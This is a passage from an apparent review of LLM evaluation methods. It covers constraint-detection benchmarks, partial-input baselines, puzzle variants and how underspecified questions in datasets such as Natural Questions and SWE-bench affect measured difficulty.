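| Procedural: a required step or time window has to be met | 17 | 99.7% | 28.0% | 0.717 |

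Models almost never missed a validity, scope or procedural constraint. Most misses involved presence constraints, the type in the car wash question. Llama 4 Scout missed 72% of the presence constraints, and GPT-5.4 missed 53% of them and none of the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed none, which fits Opper's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 and an earlier Gemini 3 Pro always answered the car wash question correctly.

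HOB has the same pattern. Its presence questions were the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models. Average accuracy was 61.5% on presence questions and 81.7% to 93.3% on the other types. This might be because presence questions often involve a short distance, a cue that models are especially likely to follow. But the March version also lists presence questions with a speed cue among the hardest combinations, so short distance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

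Sixteen pairs is a small sample, but the difference between presence and the other types is large (about 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 17 to 33). The car wash question is therefore an unusually hard case from which to generalize about unstated requirements. For most other types of constraint in CORE-100, the more common mistake was to apply a constraint that wasn't there.

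### Stating the constraint, or stating something irrelevant

Each CORE-100 scenario has two further versions of the active question. The Explicit version adds a clause that states the constraint, such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry". The SalienceControl version adds an irrelevant clause of matching length, form and position, such as one about the couch's light gray fabric cover. The difference between their scores isolates the effect of the clause's content from the effect of adding a clause.

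The irrelevant clause barely affected accuracy, changing it by between −2.3 and +0.1 percentage points compared with the plain active question. Stating the constraint raised accuracy above the SalienceControl score by 16.1 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12.4 for GPT-OSS-120B, 10.7 for Qwen3-32B, 6.6 for GPT-5.4 and 5.4 for DeepSeek R1. For the other five models, the difference was between −1.0 and +2.4 points. Most of those five had little room to improve because they already got at least 98% of the plain active questions right.

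Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an exception. It missed the constraint on 6% of the plain questions and on 5% of the questions that stated the constraint. In Jo's experiment, the same model recommended walking to the car wash in most trials even when its prompt stated that the car was in the driveway.

For the models that gained most, the full context mainly pointed to information they already had, since all current models have the information that couches are heavy. Llama 4 Scout's error rate fell from about 20% to 3% when the prompt mentioned the weight, so it can nearly always apply the constraint once somebody has identified it. The wording of the added clause accounts for some of the improvement, though. The team's rule was to state the prerequisite and never the answer, but when one of the two options is to carry the couch, "far too heavy to carry" almost gives the answer.

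The design also lacks a useful comparison, a version that mentions the constraint where it doesn't apply. For instance, the question about the gift card could add that a car has to be at the wash to get clean. A model that then switched to "drive" would be reacting to the mention of the constraint. Without such a version, CORE-100 can't be used to measure how much the gain from stating the constraint is offset by more over-activation.

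### Prompts that were supposed to help

The team tested three general instructions on both versions of each question: think step by step, list the conditions the goal requires, and break the goal into steps or resources. The third loosely resembles Jo's STAR procedure. Testing each instruction on four models (Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B) made twelve tests, all planned in advance.

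Running twelve tests makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. The team therefore used Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next smallest by 11, and so on. Only one result was still significant after this correction. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041, with a p-value of 0.0032 before the correction and 0.038 after it. Two other changes, both for the worse, would have been significant without the correction. Breaking down the goal lowered GPT-OSS-120B's selectivity by 0.056, and listing conditions lowered GPT-5.4's by 0.044.

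The team concludes that the apparent benefits of prompts largely disappear under paired scoring. Its example is a prompt that had raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on HOB by 9 points but didn't improve its selectivity on CORE-100. But ordinary scoring would have shown no real benefit on CORE-100 either, because every prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the active questions alone by just 0.4 points. Most of the change must therefore come from the different questions, the forced choice or the grading, rather than from pairing.

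A fourth instruction shows more clearly why the pairs matter. It asked models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, and to check whether their answer would still achieve the goal. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on active questions hardly changed (−0.3 points). On the removed versions, the model chose the constraint's action 31 points more often, so its selectivity fell by 0.31. A benchmark with only active questions would have made this prompt look harmless.

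These tests cover one wording of each instruction and four models, two of which already got at least 96% of the active questions right. They don't rule out that a prompt could help. They also don't contradict Jo's large gains with STAR, which came from a single question about presence and a model that got it wrong every time without help.

### A grader that failed the right answers

HOB used another model, Qwen3-32B, to grade free-text answers and gave it the hidden constraint. To test how risky this is for paired questions, the team had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers that the simple program could already read with certainty.

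The grader received a description of the constraint from the active version, even when it was grading answers to the removed version. Its grades matched the program's every time on the active, Explicit and SalienceControl versions, but on the removed versions it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong. It apparently rejected answers that recommended carrying the lamp because the description said the couch was too heavy to carry. When the instructions didn't mention the constraint, the same grader's grades matched the program's on all 480 answers.

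This mistake would have made selective models look like severe over-activators and rewarded models that always choose the cautious option. HOB's own grader was less likely to make it, because its notes for the questions with the constraint removed stated that the constraint no longer applied. Even so, the two people who checked its grading agreed with it least on those questions (87% and 75% of the time, compared with 89% to 97% on the rest). HOB's figure of 73.9% for questions without the constraint is therefore less reliable than its figure for questions with it.

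Doubtful grading may also explain a conflict with the companion paper in which Li and colleagues separate knowledge from routing. They tried the same four instructions on ten models with an earlier set of 100 HOB scenarios, and reported that every instruction raised over-activation in every model, by 28 to 65 points. On the validated pairs, the change was close to zero for most combinations of model and instruction. They also reported that turning on extended thinking made four models choose the constraint's action in roughly 80% or more of the questions where it didn't apply.

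Some of those figures can't be right. DeepSeek R1 has no setting for the amount of thinking, so changing that setting had no effect. Yet its accuracy on the removed questions was 76% in the main experiment and between 17% and 20% in the thinking experiment. One entry for Claude Opus 4.6 gives an accuracy of −0.02, which is impossible. The two papers' results for GPT-OSS-120B also differ. In the companion paper, the model mostly missed constraints, whereas on CORE-100 it more often applied them where they didn't belong. CORE-100 is the better evidence on all of these points because it has validated pairs and an objective way of reading the answers.

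The companion paper's experiments on model internals don't depend on the grader. A classifier that read Qwen3-14B's internal activations could tell prompts with the constraint active from prompts with it removed 94.5% of the time, and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. Li and colleagues take this as proof that the models represent the constraint. But they drew these scenarios from HOB, where the two versions usually differ by several words, so the classifier may have detected the difference in wording instead.

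The researchers also used activation patching. They recorded a model's internal numbers while it processed a prompt that stated the constraint, then copied them into the same model while it processed the plain active question. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 600 and changed the answers to the removed questions only slightly. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had no effect. Qwen3-14B therefore seems able to use a signal about the constraint once that signal is strong enough, which is hard to attribute to wording. However, the result comes from one layer of one model, and the patch may have had no effect in GPT-OSS-20B only because the relevant signal is somewhere else.

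### What the September version gave up

In June 2026, the project page of *The Model Says Walk* still presented the findings of the March version. One of its six headline numbers was a gain of 15 percentage points from a "one-word hint". Across 14 models, the share of questions answered correctly on all ten tries rose from 59.2% to 74.5% when the prompt hinted at the constraint. The page's explanation was that the models had the knowledge and failed only to infer that it mattered.

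The September version drops this claim because the versions of the questions with more explicit constraints had changed what was asked as well as adding information. For the car wash, the most explicit one asked how to get the car there, which practically reveals that the car has to go. The September version instead uses the Explicit and SalienceControl versions of CORE-100. In these, stating the constraint raised scores by about 6 points on average, with nearly all of the gain coming from the models that had missed the constraint most often. The figures aren't directly comparable with those in the March version, which counted a question as correct only if all ten tries were right. The team stopped using that standard as a headline measure because it mixes how well a model reasons with how much its answers vary by chance.

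Another headline result was that distance influenced the models' answers to the car wash question 9 to 38 times as much as the goal did. The team measured this by replacing parts of the question with other text and recording how much the answer moved. Those ratios came from replacement text that contradicted the original, and with neutral text they ranged from 1.2 to 19. The September version keeps only the qualitative finding that changing the distance moved every model toward driving, while changing the goal had smaller and inconsistent effects.

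The team's view of the surface cue changed too. In March it reported that weak cues misled models about as much as strong ones, and took this to mean that the problem wasn't competition between the cue and the constraint. In September it compared the same scenarios at three cue strengths and found that models did better as the cue got weaker, as the distance curves would predict.

The reported agreement between HOB's grader and human graders also fell. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.95 in the March version and 0.79 in September, when it was measured on a new sample of 300 answers. The team had deliberately included many answers that the grader marked wrong or ambiguous, so some of the drop was to be expected.

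## Experiments that remove cues or parts of the question

Researchers can also remove a whole part of a test item, such as the passage, the image or even the question itself, rather than changing a single fact as in a minimal pair. They then check whether the model still answers correctly. If it often does, a correct answer to the complete item is weak evidence that the model used that part.

### How a partial-input baseline works

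A partial-input baseline takes four steps:

1. Withhold a part that the correct answer should depend on.
2. Have the model answer anyway, with everything else unchanged.
3. Work out what chance alone would give, for example 25% for a question with four options.
4. Compare the two scores. The further the model is above chance, the further the remaining cues suffice.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, applied the method to a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. With the first sentence hidden, a simple text classifier still gave the right label 67.0% of the time on the SNLI dataset, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label.

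The cues came from the workers who wrote the second sentences. Given a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker added "not" to write a false sentence and a motive ("to help provide for her family") to write one that might be true. The word "cat" also signaled a false sentence, probably because many of the original photos showed dogs. The best model that read both sentences was right on 93.4% of the examples the classifier had solved and 72.7% of the rest. That gap suggests the model relied on the same cues, although the remaining examples may simply have been harder.

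Researchers can go wrong at the third step. Suppose a model scores 60% on a two-option image test and 50% without the images. It seems to keep 83% of its accuracy, but tossing a coin also gives 50%. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this with

retention = (accuracy without the image − c) / (accuracy with the image − c)

where c is the chance level. In the example, retention is zero. The correction made a large difference for one small model on two real benchmarks, BLINK and MathVerse. The uncorrected ratios were almost equal (0.83 and 0.85), but the corrected ones were 0.27 and 0.66.

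### Answer options without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model clearly beat always choosing the most common correct letter, by up to 33 percentage points. Those models, such as Llama 2, are now obsolete, but Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with 12 newer models, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions where chance is about 25%.

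The most thorough recent test is in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026), which uses 11,990 four-option questions from the exam for prospective appellate judges in Ukraine. One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The right answer is "minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option is "various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the Civil Code could recognize the first phrase as real legal language without seeing the question.

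Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% from the options alone. To filter out questions that could be answered this way, Ovcharov showed Haiku each set of options eight times in shuffled orders and dropped any question it got right at least five times. Haiku scored below chance on the remaining 8,128 questions, but some stronger models did not.

| Model | Options only | Expected from position habit | Difference |
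|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

The third column is needed because models choose some answer positions more often than others. Llama 3.1 8B chose option A 92% of the time, and A was correct in 29% of the questions, so it scored above the 25% expected from random guessing without using the content of the options. The other 13 models Ovcharov tested also scored within about three percentage points of the accuracy that their position preferences alone would produce.

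For three models, Ovcharov checked this more directly by moving the right answer into each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content, its accuracy at each position equals how often it chooses that position. Those four rates add up to 100%, so they average 25% even if the model strongly favors one position. Sonnet 4.6 was right 12.2% of the time when the answer came first and 65.0% when it came last, but its average was about 36%, so it was also using the content. GPT-5.6 averaged about 50%.

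Haiku scored below chance because the cleaning kept the questions where Haiku's top choice was wrong. So a filter built with one model produces a test that is unfair to that model and that a better model may still be able to exploit. Gururangan and colleagues had anticipated a related problem, which is that deleting every false sentence containing "no" makes "no" a sign that a sentence isn't false.

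Writing options that depend on the question prevents models from answering from the options alone. LEXam, a benchmark from Swiss law exams, has options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question and mean nothing without it. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% when given only those options.

Answer options can also mislead a model. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed the options from a test about what characters in a story believe. Models that reason before answering improved substantially, while Qwen3-8B's score without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. When the options were present, the reasoning models had apparently been rationalizing one of them.

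### Image questions without the image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without supplying the images or mentioning that they were missing. The models often described the nonexistent image in detail and based their answers on that description. The table shows accuracy first without the image, then with it. The scores without the image come from the published counts of correct answers.

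| Benchmark | Chance | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 25% | 47.9% / 76.0% | 49.6% / 68.0% | 44.6% / 81.0% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8% / 61.5% | 44.9% / 63.5% | 32.1% / 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9% / 65.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 37.9% / 77.8% |

Asadi and colleagues report that models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average without the images, across a larger set of benchmarks, but they didn't correct for chance. After correction, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept between 57% and 64% of its advantage over chance on these three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 between 45% and 57%, and Gemini 3 Pro between 25% and 35%. They also state that every model's score without the images was larger than the gain from adding the images. By their own counts, this is wrong for Gemini 3 Pro on the two medical and biological benchmarks.

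They then removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated about three quarters of each benchmark. Much of that would have happened by luck, since at least one of three models guessing independently among four options would be right on 58% of questions. The cleaned MicroVQA shows the same side effect as the Ukrainian exam, with GPT-5.1 scoring 15.4% when given the images, which is below chance.

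Questions without answer options leave less room for guessing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has 522 questions about things an image or video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, while people scored 93.1% with them. Without them, the model answered only four questions correctly on all three attempts, and its correct answers were mostly to questions with two possible answers. Factors other than format also matter. On *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, removing the images but keeping any answer options cut Gemini 3 Flash's score from 45.2% to 20.4%.

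Why would a model trained on images learn to do without them? Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible one that ignores it. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image. The difference between the two models' average training error is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

This is the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known, much like the context term in Cheng and Cotterell's theorem. If the wording leaves two equally likely answers and the image settles which is right, the difference is 1 bit. If the wording already makes one of the two answers 95% likely, the difference is only about 0.29 bits, so training does little to make the model use the image. The formula doesn't show that any particular model ignores the image. In tests of five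 models on questions from ten fields, at least one model answered correctly without the image on 46.1% of the questions. The benefit of seeing the image ranged from 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the field.

The cues that replace an image can come from general knowledge or from patterns in the benchmark. A model may know how tall refrigerators usually are. It may also learn that the answer to a counting question is usually "2", which was true of more than half the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a benchmark about space and distance. To separate the two sources, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, split a benchmark into parts, trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in all but one part, and tested it on the remaining part. They repeated this for each part. Any improvement over the untrained model must come from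 patterns in the benchmark.

This training added 17.9 points on VSI-Bench. It added nothing on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images. Success on MMMU therefore seems to come mostly from knowledge. The method also reveals weaknesses that an ordinary image-free test misses. Before training, the model scored at about the 25% chance level on both MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on that part of VSI-Bench.

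### Exploiting flaws or working out the question

Many researchers treat an above-chance score as a sign that the benchmark is flawed or that the model is using shortcuts. Balepur and colleagues (2025) argue that the model may instead work out the likely question by reasoning, and they give one example of a shortcut and one of this reasoning.

In one case, a model saw only the options "oil", "coal", "trees" and "aluminum". It noted that only trees are renewable, guessed that the question was about renewable resources, and chose trees. This strategy takes knowledge of what teachers ask and of the science being tested. In another case, the hidden question was which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen,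 a strategy that requires no knowledge of chemistry. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the bottle.

To find out which strategy is more common, the researchers read 180 of the models' written explanations for ARC. When a model had guessed a question, the guess matched the real one 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% of the time if its answer was wrong. Superficial cues were more common when the answer was wrong. These results support the more generous interpretation, but less strongly than they appear to, because a model that guesses the question correctly will usually choose the right option too. The model could also pick an option first and then invent a question to fit it.

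In the 2024 study, Balepur and colleagues had partly dealt with this by making each model write down a question before answering it. Accuracy was similar to when the model simply chose an option. They also looked at 43 cases in which Llama 2 had chosen the right option and written a question that one of the options could answer. Only 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original. So models can sometimes reconstruct the question, but this doesn't account for all of their success.

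Memorization is another possible explanation, because the Ukrainian exam has been public since July 2024. Ovcharov hid one wrong option from each question in a sample and asked the models to reproduce it, a task that knowing the law would hardly help with. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they had probably seen some of the exam. But they were no better at answering those questions from the options alone, so memorization is probably not the main cause.

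If the models were mainly deducing the hidden question, more reasoning should help them. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to think step by step raised its score from 73.8% to 80.5% with the question, but only from 34.3% to 38.8% without it, a change small enough to be chance. This fits a simpler explanation for the exam, that strong models recognize which option sounds like real law. That takes legal knowledge, but not the ability to apply the law to a question. Ovcharov didn't test people on the options alone, so a Ukrainian lawyer might do as well as the models.

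Whichever explanation is right, an above-chance score without the questions shows that a model would get some answers right whether or not it saw them. It doesn't show that the model ignores the questions when it has them. GPT-5.6 scored about 96% on a sample of the cleaned exam with the questions included, so they clearly helped.

Guessing a question from its options also requires filling in missing context, as the car wash question does. But the options "oil, coal, trees, aluminum" hint at the right answer, while the distance of 50 meters in the car wash question suggests the wrong one. A model could be very good at following helpful cues and still fail when the most obvious cue is misleading.

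### Famous puzzles made trivial

Another kind of test keeps the form of a familiar question but removes what made it difficult. In one well-known puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colors meet, both turn the third color. The chameleons can never all end up the same color. Two colors would first have to become equal in number, but each meeting changes the difference between any two colors by 0 or 3, and the differences start at 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of 3.

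Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, changed the 13 to 15, so that there are as many purple chameleons as yellow ones. These can pair off, and all of them turn maroon. The researchers made 97 such "unpuzzles" by editing famous puzzles as little as possible.

A model might fail an unpuzzle because it can't solve the easy problem, or because the wording leads it to answer the famous puzzle instead. To separate these explanations, the researchers rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with a new setting and the same logic. In one, the chameleons became soccer fans who switch teams when they meet.

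| Model | Original puzzles (97) | Unpuzzles (97) | Unpuzzles (64) | Reworded unpuzzles (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 55% | 63% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 55% | 66% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 75% | 80% |

All ten models in the full comparison did worse on the easy versions, by between 13.4 points (o3) and 61.9 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Many wrong answers were solutions to the famous puzzle, whose wording works as a surface cue here. In 22 of its 97 responses, o1 reached a wrong answer by reproducing the original solution almost exactly.

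All nine models in the smaller test improved by 5 to 19 percentage points when the wording was unfamiliar. With 64 questions, 5 points is only about three answers, but all nine models would be unlikely to improve by chance. Familiar wording explains only part of the failures, because o1 missed half of the 64 unpuzzles and still missed 41% after the rewording. Either it struggled with the easy problems, or some of them were less obvious than the researchers intended.

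The design also makes the questions odd. Hardly anyone would describe 47 chameleons in such detail to ask something trivial, and a reader who knows the original, whether a person or a model, might mistakenly assume that the changed number is a typo.

The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and the weakness was already shrinking. On the 64 questions, o3 scored 75% on the unpuzzles and 73% on the original puzzles. The large drops for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are therefore a poor guide to current models.

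### Language puzzles in a disguised spelling

*LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes the benefit of already knowing a language without making the problem easier. It starts from 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each problem gives some words or sentences in a foreign language with translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate more. A model that already knows the language can translate without working out the rules.

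To prevent this, the researchers swapped letters throughout the foreign text, following rules for each problem that kept it solvable. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is -siz, -suz, -süz or -sız, depending on the last vowel before it. Swapping vowels at random would destroy that pattern, so they kept the related vowels together. They also removed the names of the languages.

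The best models scored about 59% on the original problems. After the rewriting, GPT-5 scored highest at 48%, but it got only 31% on the hardest problems. The 48% is a 2025 result, and much stronger models have come out since.

Several findings suggest that knowledge of the languages had raised the original scores. Swapping the letters generally lowered scores more for widely spoken languages, by as much as 59 points on a Japanese problem. The drop was about as large on five new problems that the organizers hadn't yet published online, so memorized answers can't be the only cause. The researchers also ran a partial-input baseline, which removed the information needed to work out the rules. GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, in one case by translating "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh. With the letters swapped, it got 2%.

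But disguised text is also harder to read. The researchers gave 172 people either an original or a rewritten version of one of six fairly easy problems, and those with the rewritten version scored 5.7 points lower. On the same problems, reasoning models lost 5.8 points. So at least on easy problems, these models lost about as much as people did, and GPT-5's drop should not be attributed entirely to lost knowledge of the languages.

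The rewriting could also hurt models in a way that doesn't affect people. Models process text in chunks based on common letter sequences, and the swaps break those up. The researchers had one model, Aya-23-35B, process the letters separately, and this didn't help. But that model scored below 9% in every version of the test, so it had little room to show a difference.

In a small follow-up on two of the problems, the researchers gave four models written guidance on how to solve them. The average score on the rewritten versions rose from 66% to 76%. The guidance supplied part of the reasoning that the benchmark tests, so the higher score is evidence only that the models could use the guidance.

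## How much benchmark difficulty comes from missing context

Natural Questions, a benchmark built from real Google searches, includes the question "Who is the richest club in the championship?" The wording leaves open which championship, which year and what counts as rich. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, argue that widely used benchmarks contain many such questions, and that these make models look less capable than they are. They tried to measure the effect in four steps:

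1. A small model, Qwen3-4B, classified 3,824 questions from four benchmarks as fully specified or underspecified.
2. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered all of them.
3. The same two models rewrote the underspecified questions to make them fully specified. For this they received the correct answer and the classifier's reasoning.
4. Each model answered the questions that the other had rewritten.

The classifier flagged 15.9% of questions from TriviaQA, a quiz collection, and 53.4% of those from FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several articles. In the version Huang and colleagues published in July 2026, the highest share is over 60%.

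Both models did significantly worse on the flagged questions in every benchmark. That is weak evidence about the cause, because the flagged questions may also concern more obscure subjects. The fourth step gives better evidence because it compares two versions of the same question. This table gives the scores on the flagged questions before and after rewriting. "Overlap" measures how many words the model's answer shares with the answer key, and "judged" is another language model's rating of whether the answer agrees with the key.

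| Benchmark | GPT-4o, overlap | GPT-4o, judged | Gemini, overlap | Gemini, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% → 57.3% | 58.0% → 73.4% | 38.8% → 50.0% | 54.9% → 68.1% |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% → 51.8% | 42.2% → 61.3% | 41.2% → 50.6% | 45.3% → 60.5% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% → 83.6% | 84.3% → 92.8% | 76.0% → 74.4% | 84.3% → 87.6% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% → 41.6% | 27.2% → 51.5% | 37.1% → 46.5% | 42.0% → 54.6% |

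All but one of the scores rose. (The paper's running text gives higher figures than its tables for two of the results. The figures here are from the tables.)

### How much of the lost score came back

Huang and colleagues think the gains suggest that unclear wording, not the models' limitations, is the main source of errors on the flagged questions. Their own scores are hard to reconcile with this. By the judged scores, GPT-4o lost 72.8 points on the flagged FRAMES questions and regained 24.3 of them, about a third, after the rewriting. Across the eight combinations of model and benchmark, rewriting recovered between 21% and 54% of the lost points, and more than half only for GPT-4o on TriviaQA.

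The effect on a whole benchmark is smaller still, because scores on the unflagged questions don't change. On FRAMES, GPT-4o's gain of 24.3 points on the 53.4% of questions that were flagged would raise its total score by about 13 points. Gemini's total would rise by about 7. On TriviaQA, the totals would rise by 1.4 and 0.5 points, respectively. So even if more than half of a benchmark's questions are underspecified, missing context may account for much less than half of its difficulty.

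### What the classifier counts as underspecified

The classifier matched existing labels on 71% of 855 questions, about half of which were underspecified. It was right on 77% of another 150 questions, whose labels an expert in formal linguistics had checked.

An error rate of 23% matters most where few questions are underspecified. A classifier that wrongly flags 23% of clear questions would flag 23% of a benchmark even if none of its questions were underspecified. Qwen3-4B flagged only 15.9% of TriviaQA, so it must wrongly flag fewer clear questions there, but many of those flags could still be mistakes. Errors affect the FRAMES figure less. If the classifier mislabels 23% of clear questions and 23% of underspecified ones, a flagged share of 53.4% implies a true share of about 56%. But nobody measured its error rate on FRAMES.

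The instructions to the classifier contained no definition of "underspecified", although Huang had already found that a more detailed prompt helps. In Huang (2025), in *Who won the last elections?*, a master's thesis, models detected underspecified questions significantly better when the prompt included a list of the types. The 2026 paper has such a list but used it only to guide the expert's labels:

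- A necessary part is missing, as in "what's the capital?"
- A word or name has several possible referents, such as "the Giants", who could be the football team or the baseball team.
- The perspective or level of detail is open. A question about when the First World War broke out could concern politics or the fighting.
- The standard is open, as in a request for the "best" smartwatches.

Some of these do much more harm than others. Nobody can name "the capital" without knowing the country, but most people would answer "1914" to the question about the war and be understood.

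### How a rewrite can give the answer away

GPT-4o answered the question about the richest club with "Leicester City", which didn't match the answer key. This was a reasonable answer, because Leicester City played in the Championship, English football's second division, in the 2023–24 season. The rewritten question was "which club in the English Premier League generated the highest revenue", based on the latest financial reports. GPT-4o then answered "Manchester City", which matched the key.

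The rewrite specified the year and the meaning of "richest", as intended, but it also moved the question from the second division to the first. Nothing in the original wording points to the Premier League, so the rewriter presumably chose that league because it had seen the answer. The new answer shows that a model can name the Premier League club that earns the most, but it isn't evidence that the model had failed to understand the original question.

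The rewriter's instructions encouraged this kind of change by requiring a question that the supplied answer would settle "without dispute". It is hard to avoid showing the rewriter the answer, because when a question has several readings, the answer key may be the only evidence of which one its writer meant. But seeing the answer also lets the rewriter add clues to it. Suppose the question is "When did the nuclear accident happen?" and the key gives April 26, 1986. Adding the name Chernobyl only identifies which accident is meant, while adding that it happened in the spring of 1986 gives away most of the answer.

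Huang and colleagues call their experiment an upper-bound analysis and acknowledge that no person reviewed the rewrites, some of which may have become "overly trivial". The bound isn't strict, though, because the classifier still flagged 14% to 28% of the rewritten questions, and better rewrites might have raised the scores further.

Huang and colleagues rewrote only the flagged questions. As a control to measure the leakage, they could have had the same models rewrite the fully specified questions too, again with access to the answers. Those questions had no missing context to restore, so any gain would have come from added clues or simpler wording.

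### Rewriting without the answer

Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, but their rewriting guidelines didn't call for including the answer in the question. They collected 653 questions with pictures from Korean online communities. GPT-5.1 rewrote each question to put into words what the user had relied on the picture to show, and three people checked the results. For example, a question about how to "remove this" became a question about how to remove the metal fitting left behind by a white ceiling hook.

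Rewriting the questions raised scores from 48.0% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 48.5% to 56.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 21.2% to 43.0% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. Web search on the original questions helped GPT-5 less, adding 7.6 points compared with 9.6 for rewriting, probably because a search works poorly until the model has worked out what the user is asking about.

Choi and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the difficulty to underspecified questions "instead of model capability", but it is doubtful that the two can be separated here. In one example, a player asks whether there are more baby dragons besides the three in the picture. The rewritten question names the game, *Genshin Impact*, and the character who assigns the quest. Another player would recognize the game from the picture, so a model that can't do so lacks a relevant ability. The large gain for GPT-5-Nano fits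 this interpretation, since a weak model has the most to gain from being told what is in the picture.

The scores also come from unusually hard questions. Choi and colleagues dropped the questions that three older models had answered well, which removed 87.6% of those remaining at that stage. The gains therefore don't measure how much missing context affects ordinary questions from these communities.

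### Coding tasks that nobody could complete as described

Missing context can be a bigger problem in coding benchmarks, where answers are usually graded by a fixed set of software tests. In SWE-bench, a model receives a problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code, and has to fix the problem. Hidden tests then check its changes. In one task, a user reported that a function ignores one of its settings. To pass, the model must make the function display a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers chose in a later discussion, which the model can't see.

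OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task for two faults, and OpenAI kept the most severe rating for each fault. By this standard, 38.3% of the tasks had underspecified descriptions and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI rejected 68.3% of the tasks for these or other reasons and chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified.

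The 38.3% figure is a high estimate because one developer's objection was enough to flag a description, and OpenAI describes the filter as probably overzealous. The average developer flagged between 12.8% of the descriptions, if no two developers ever flagged the same one, and 38.3%, if all three always agreed.

The two faults usually occurred together. Since 38.3% and 61.1% add up to more than 68.3%, at least 31.1% of the tasks must have had both, or about four fifths of the tasks with underspecified descriptions. A vague description is a serious problem mainly when the tests accept only one of the solutions it allows.

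GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% in the original benchmark. The new set contained a larger share of quick tasks, which explains part of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. OpenAI removed the faulty tasks rather than adding the missing context to their descriptions, so this comparison doesn't show what GPT-4o could have done with that context.

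### The 2026 reassessment

Three developers had approved every task in SWE-bench Verified, but this screening missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

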